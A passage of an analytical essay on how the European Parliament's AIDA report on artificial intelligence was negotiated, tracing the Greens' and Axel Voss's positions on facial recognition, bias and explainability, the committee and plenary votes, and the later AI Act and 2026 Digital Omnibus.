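He acknowledged the dangers in paragraph 63, where he recognised serious wrongdoing within the EU and criticised private firms for selling sensitive data. His proposal also stops short of blanket surveillance, because it is restricted to selected places and serious crimes. But his own examples differ greatly in proportionality, since finding a trafficking victim can justify an intrusion that a parking fine can't. His claim about neutrality is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 69, where he wrote that algorithms learn to be as discriminatory as the society they observe.

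The committee removed most of this. Paragraph 87 of the European Parliament's final report states that biometric AI can be "intrusive and damaging or beneficial", and no longer lists useful applications. Paragraph 88 warns of mass surveillance and threats to privacy. The attack on bans is gone from paragraph 86, but the demand for a prior analysis of proportionality and necessity remains. The section on policing no longer mentions facial recognition. It describes AI in general terms as useful against crime, then warns about automated discrimination and calls for human oversight and means of redress.

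The resolution's warning about mass surveillance became the headline of Pingen's (2022) summary for a legal news service, *MEPs Warn against Mass Surveillance through AI*. But the AIDA report does not repeat the ban that Parliament had demanded in October. The committee dropped Voss's endorsement of police facial recognition but did not adopt Geese's position. MEPs outside the Greens could also have pressed for the change, since the October report had needed a majority.

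### Bias and explainability

In paragraph 114, Voss wrote that efforts to remove all bias from algorithms were often misguided, because they wrongly suggested that bias-free data existed. He therefore wanted lawmakers to revisit the requirement in the Commission's AI Act proposal that training data be "complete and free of errors". The Socialists and The Left each proposed deleting the paragraph. The Greens proposed deleting only the request to revisit the requirement, and kept his criticism of complete "de-biasing" (amendment 900).

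Both sides had a reasonable case. No large data set is free of errors, so a company could never be sure that it had complied. But developers can find and reduce many errors, so the impossibility of perfect data is no argument against a demanding standard. The final report falls between the two positions. Paragraph 138 describes error-free data as "very difficult or near impossible to achieve", which supporters of a softer rule could quote, but it does not ask lawmakers to revisit the requirement. It also calls for more transparent data sets and suggests that the EU consider mandatory human rights checks early in development, an idea from Renew.

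Paragraph 115 concerned the duty to explain how an AI system works or reaches its decisions. Voss called such obligations helpful "in certain cases", said that explanations might not always be possible, and wanted to balance the obligations against companies' interest in trade secrets. The Greens proposed saying instead that "meaningful" obligations were helpful "in many cases". They accepted that explanations might not always be possible, but wanted to delete the reference to trade secrets. They also wanted to delete Voss's support for making AI systems identify themselves as AI and keep accessible logs, although one would expect the Greens to favour both safeguards.

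The committee adopted the Greens' sentence word for word in paragraph 139 of the European Parliament's final report. It then added a version of a Renew amendment on protecting trade secrets from illegal practices such as industrial espionage. This concern is narrower than Voss's, because a company can protect its secrets from spies and still have to explain to someone why its software rejected their loan application. The two safeguards that the Greens had cut appear elsewhere in the report. Paragraph 142 calls for developers of high-risk AI to keep secure, accessible logs, and paragraph 227 supports a consumer's right to know when they are dealing with an AI.

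## Why did Geese vote for the final report, and what did it leave unsettled?

Geese voted for the report in committee on 22 March 2022, but she gave no formal explanation of her vote when it reached the plenary. The most likely reason is that the negotiators had removed the passages the Greens disliked most and added some of the Greens' own. The report left open who should supervise AI and whether the police may use facial recognition. The AI Act settled both questions in 2024, but in 2025 the EU began arguing again about how heavily to regulate AI.

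### The last weeks of negotiation

In the first debate on the amendments, on 13 January 2022, the groups disagreed about how the coming AI rules should fit with the GDPR, according to Agence Europe. On 10 February, Voss told the committee that the same subjects kept causing trouble: data protection and the GDPR, data generated by AI, geopolitics, and whether to mention China by name. He added that time was short and there was pressure to compromise.

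Agence Europe reported that other members also had complaints that day. Benifei liked the changes to the first section but said much work remained on issues that mattered to the Socialists. Andrus Ansip of Renew wanted to leave law enforcement out of the report because Parliament would have to debate police use of AI later anyway. Geert Bourgeois, a Belgian member of the ECR, warned against overburdening small companies, and Pernando Barrena of The Left thought the text still lacked safeguards for democracy.

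Forty days later, every compromise amendment passed. Bertuzzi (2022, *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence*) reported that members from the left to the centre had insisted on removing Voss's calls to reform the GDPR, and that the negotiators had aligned the wording with the EU's existing data strategy. So the Greens were probably one of several groups that helped to win the changes on data protection. On geopolitics, the emphasis moved to cooperation with like-minded democracies. On policing, the committee left out facial recognition, which was roughly half of what Ansip had wanted.

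The distribution of votes in the committee helps explain why Voss conceded so much. His EPP and Renew had 14 of the 33 votes cast on 22 March. Adding the three ECR members would have given them 17, a bare majority, and Renew had attacked several parts of the draft. The six Socialists were safer partners. Once they agreed, Voss did not need the Greens' three votes, so the Greens' influence probably depended on how often the Socialists wanted the same thing. Still, Voss had a reason to want the Greens' support, since a non-binding resolution carries more weight with a broad majority behind it.

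### The committee and plenary votes

The committee adopted the report by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The plenary followed on 3 May by 495 to 34, with 102 abstentions. The table combines the committee's roll call with the European Parliament figures for the plenary:

| Group | Committee: for / against / abstaining | Plenary: for / against / abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| EPP | 9 / 0 / 0 | 155 / 0 / 0 |
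| S&D | 6 / 0 / 0 | 132 / 0 / 1 |
| Renew | 5 / 0 / 0 | 95 / 1 / 0 |
| Greens/EFA | 3 / 0 / 0 | 63 / 0 / 2 |
| Identity and Democracy | 0 / 0 / 3 | 22 / 2 / 34 |
| ECR | 0 / 0 / 3 | 3 / 0 / 51 |
| The Left | 0 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 26 / 8 |
| Non-attached | 2 / 0 / 0 | 25 / 5 / 6 |

The three Greens in the committee vote were Geese, Boeselager and Van Sparrentak. The roll call in the European Parliament minutes covers only the vote on the whole text, so Geese may have supported the report while disliking individual compromises in it.

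Members who disagree with a committee's report can ask to attach a short minority opinion. The contents page of the European Parliament report lists only the resolution, Voss's explanatory statement and the record of the vote. Even The Left, which voted against the report, did not attach a minority opinion.

Geese spoke in the plenary debate on the morning of 3 May. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2022) list Boeselager as the group's speaker and place Geese later, directly after Tudorache and before Van Sparrentak. The minutes do not record what they said. Mangin, in *European Parliament sets out a roadmap to 2030*, reported that several members raised concerns about surveillance and facial recognition in public spaces. That would fit Geese's statement of October 2021, but Mangin does not name the members.

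Geese had supported the text in committee and spoken in the debate, so she was very probably among the 63 Greens who voted for it in plenary. This is slightly less certain than her committee vote because the group totals do not identify the two Greens who abstained or the six who did not vote. The plenary also voted on amendments that day, but the minutes record only the adoption of the resolution and leave the amendment results to an annex.

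### Why she probably voted for it

The table of contents of the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2022) lists members' explanations of their votes on five other reports that day, but none on AIDA's. The reasons below are therefore inferences from the AIDA report, Boeselager's comments on it and Geese's other statements.

Boeselager told Bertuzzi that the Greens had obtained "strong language" on giving researchers, start-ups and small firms access to the AI economy, including training data. He also wanted to stop the concentration in the data economy from spreading to AI, a risk the committee had warned about in text taken from the Greens' amendments. As the group's coordinator, Geese presumably knew and accepted this assessment, though she may have ranked the gains differently.

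She also had little reason to reject a report for caring about competitiveness, because she thought that strict rules for large platforms could be good for European business. In September 2021, while AIDA was still holding hearings, she told eco, a German internet industry association, that bold versions of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms, would help to give Europe's digital economy "an entirely new impetus" (*The Parliamentary View*, 2021). The final report, which attributed Europe's weakness partly to those platforms, was much closer to this view than Voss's draft had been.

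Geese had to accept a report that still presented AI as a global contest and did not repeat the demand for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, which she had campaigned for. But the report did not withdraw Parliament's October 2021 demand for that ban, so the Greens could still take it into the negotiations on the AI Act. Voting against the report would not have stopped it, since it had 22 other votes in committee. It would only have made it awkward for the Greens to quote the paragraphs they had written.

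Geese may also have voted for the report to avoid weakening her group. A coordinator who votes against a deal her own group's negotiator made undermines the group in its next negotiation. Her vote is therefore good evidence that she found the report acceptable, but weaker evidence that she liked it.

### Why The Left and the ECR refused

The Left had asked for more than the committee would accept. In February Barrena said he wanted AI "based on higher standards". The final report contained no ban on facial recognition, and it supported the regulatory sandboxes that his group had attacked. The Greens had asked for sandboxes themselves, so accepting them was no concession.

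The ECR abstained for the opposite reason. Its negotiator, Bourgeois, called the adoption a missed opportunity in a 22 March press statement republished by IEU Monitoring (2022). He thought that the report should have told the EU to "wake up", but that this message had been "lost in compromises" and a "myriad of different topics". He blamed what he saw as the left's aversion to competitiveness.

Bourgeois was right that the language had become milder and that the report was sprawling, with a resolution of 58 pages. But the left was not the only cause of the length, since Voss's own unabridged version was almost as long. The report also kept its message that Europe was falling behind. Bourgeois's irritation is some evidence that the left's gains were real, though a group that has just abstained has good reason to exaggerate its losses.

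### What Voss kept

Voss also voted for the report, which included several things he wanted. Bertuzzi reported that Voss got his text on the risk-based approach, regulatory sandboxes and the use of AI in law enforcement into the report, though the wording on the first two was stricter than he had proposed. Voss also kept a "roadmap" of recommendations up to 2030, which covers everything from research and talent to cybersecurity and military use, and the emphasis on AI's benefits.

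In his statement after the committee vote, Voss repeated that Europe needed a legal framework with space for innovation and "maximum investment". He also used the progressive groups' vocabulary, calling for a "human-centric and trustworthy approach" based on fundamental rights. Each side could therefore present the result as its own. This is common with such resolutions, because nobody has to apply them to a particular company or police force.

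The groups disagreed about what the report meant for the AI Act. Colleagues accused Voss of trying to link the two, according to Bertuzzi, and several parliamentary officials warned against exaggerating the connection. Parliament said in its press release after the plenary vote, collected by IEU Monitoring (2022), that the report would feed into work on the Act. Svenja Hahn, Renew's coordinator, called it crucial to implement the report's main points in the Act. Benifei, who had also voted for the report, promised to keep fighting biometric recognition in public spaces. He and Tudorache were Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, so they could continue the argument while negotiating the binding law.

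### What the AI Act decided

Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023 and approved the final law on 13 March 2024, according to the procedure listed in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023). Between the two dates, it had to agree on a text with the national governments. The outcome on the points disputed in AIDA was mixed:

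- **Facial recognition:** Parliament's position in 2023 was to ban real-time biometric identification in public places. The final law bans it for the police, with exceptions such as searching for trafficking victims, preventing a terrorist attack and finding suspects of serious crimes. This is stricter than what Voss had proposed in 2021 but weaker than the ban Geese wanted.
- **Low-risk AI:** Most low-risk systems face only voluntary codes of conduct, which is close to Voss's self-regulation. But providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious.
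- **Training data:** The data for high-risk systems must be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". Voss had wanted lawmakers to reconsider the absolute version of this rule, and they did. The Greens had tried to delete his request.
- **Supervision:** The law created a European AI Board of national representatives, as Voss had preferred, and an AI Office inside the Commission. It did not create a separate EU agency.
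- **Sandboxes:** Every member state must take part in at least one.

These results can't be attributed to the AIDA report, because the governments could veto the law and Parliament's resolution had never bound them.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission revived the argument about regulatory burden with the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws that it presented as simplification. Greens/EFA's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), published the day before, warned that the plan could weaken the GDPR and the AI Act. Van Sparrentak argued that clearer guidance, helpdesks and consistent enforcement would help companies more than reopening the laws. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Pirate in the group, objected to narrowing the definition of personal data and to giving developers more freedom to train AI on it.

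Much of this repeats the dispute with Voss over whether data protection holds back European AI. But the Greens had become more specific about supervision. They now asked for an independent Digital Enforcement Agency, a choice they had left open in 2021.

The part of the package on AI moved fastest. In *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (29 April 2026), Greens/EFA accused the EPP and the responsible Commission vice-president of halting the talks with far-right support. This is one party's account of a twelve-hour negotiation. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

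The deal postponed the obligations for high-risk AI, which were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products as a safety component. The deal also banned "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people without their consent. Morais Leitão's *European Parliament approves Digital Omnibus package on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the deal changed the rules on sandboxes and bias detection and gave the AI Office more powers. The law published by the European Parliament (2026) amends the AI Act and two regulations on aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR, so that dispute continued separately.

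The Greens again disliked the starting point and mostly voted for the result. Pisonero Hernández, in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, reported that the Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the AI Act and thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail". But in Greens/EFA's *Nudifier ban*, Van Sparrentak called the outcome a "Green win" and said the group had kept deregulation to a minimum. The Act's central obligations were delayed by more than a year, which is a large concession to call minimal, although the delay changes when companies must comply more than what they must do.

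According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 35 Greens voted for the deal, 2 against and 9 abstained, a less united vote than in 2022. Most of The Left voted against and most of the ECR abstained, as they had on the AIDA report.

Van Sparrentak and Gregorová, not Geese, negotiated the AI Omnibus for the Greens, and their statements show the group's position, not necessarily hers. By then Geese was the Greens/EFA group's digital expert and a full member of the Industry Committee, where she negotiated a report on technological sovereignty in 2025. In Greens/EFA's *Quote from MEP Alexandra Geese*, she said Europe's economy, public services and even democracy relied on digital infrastructure "we neither build nor control". She now shared Voss's worry about dependence on foreign technology, but her statement did not call for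 lighter regulation as the remedy.
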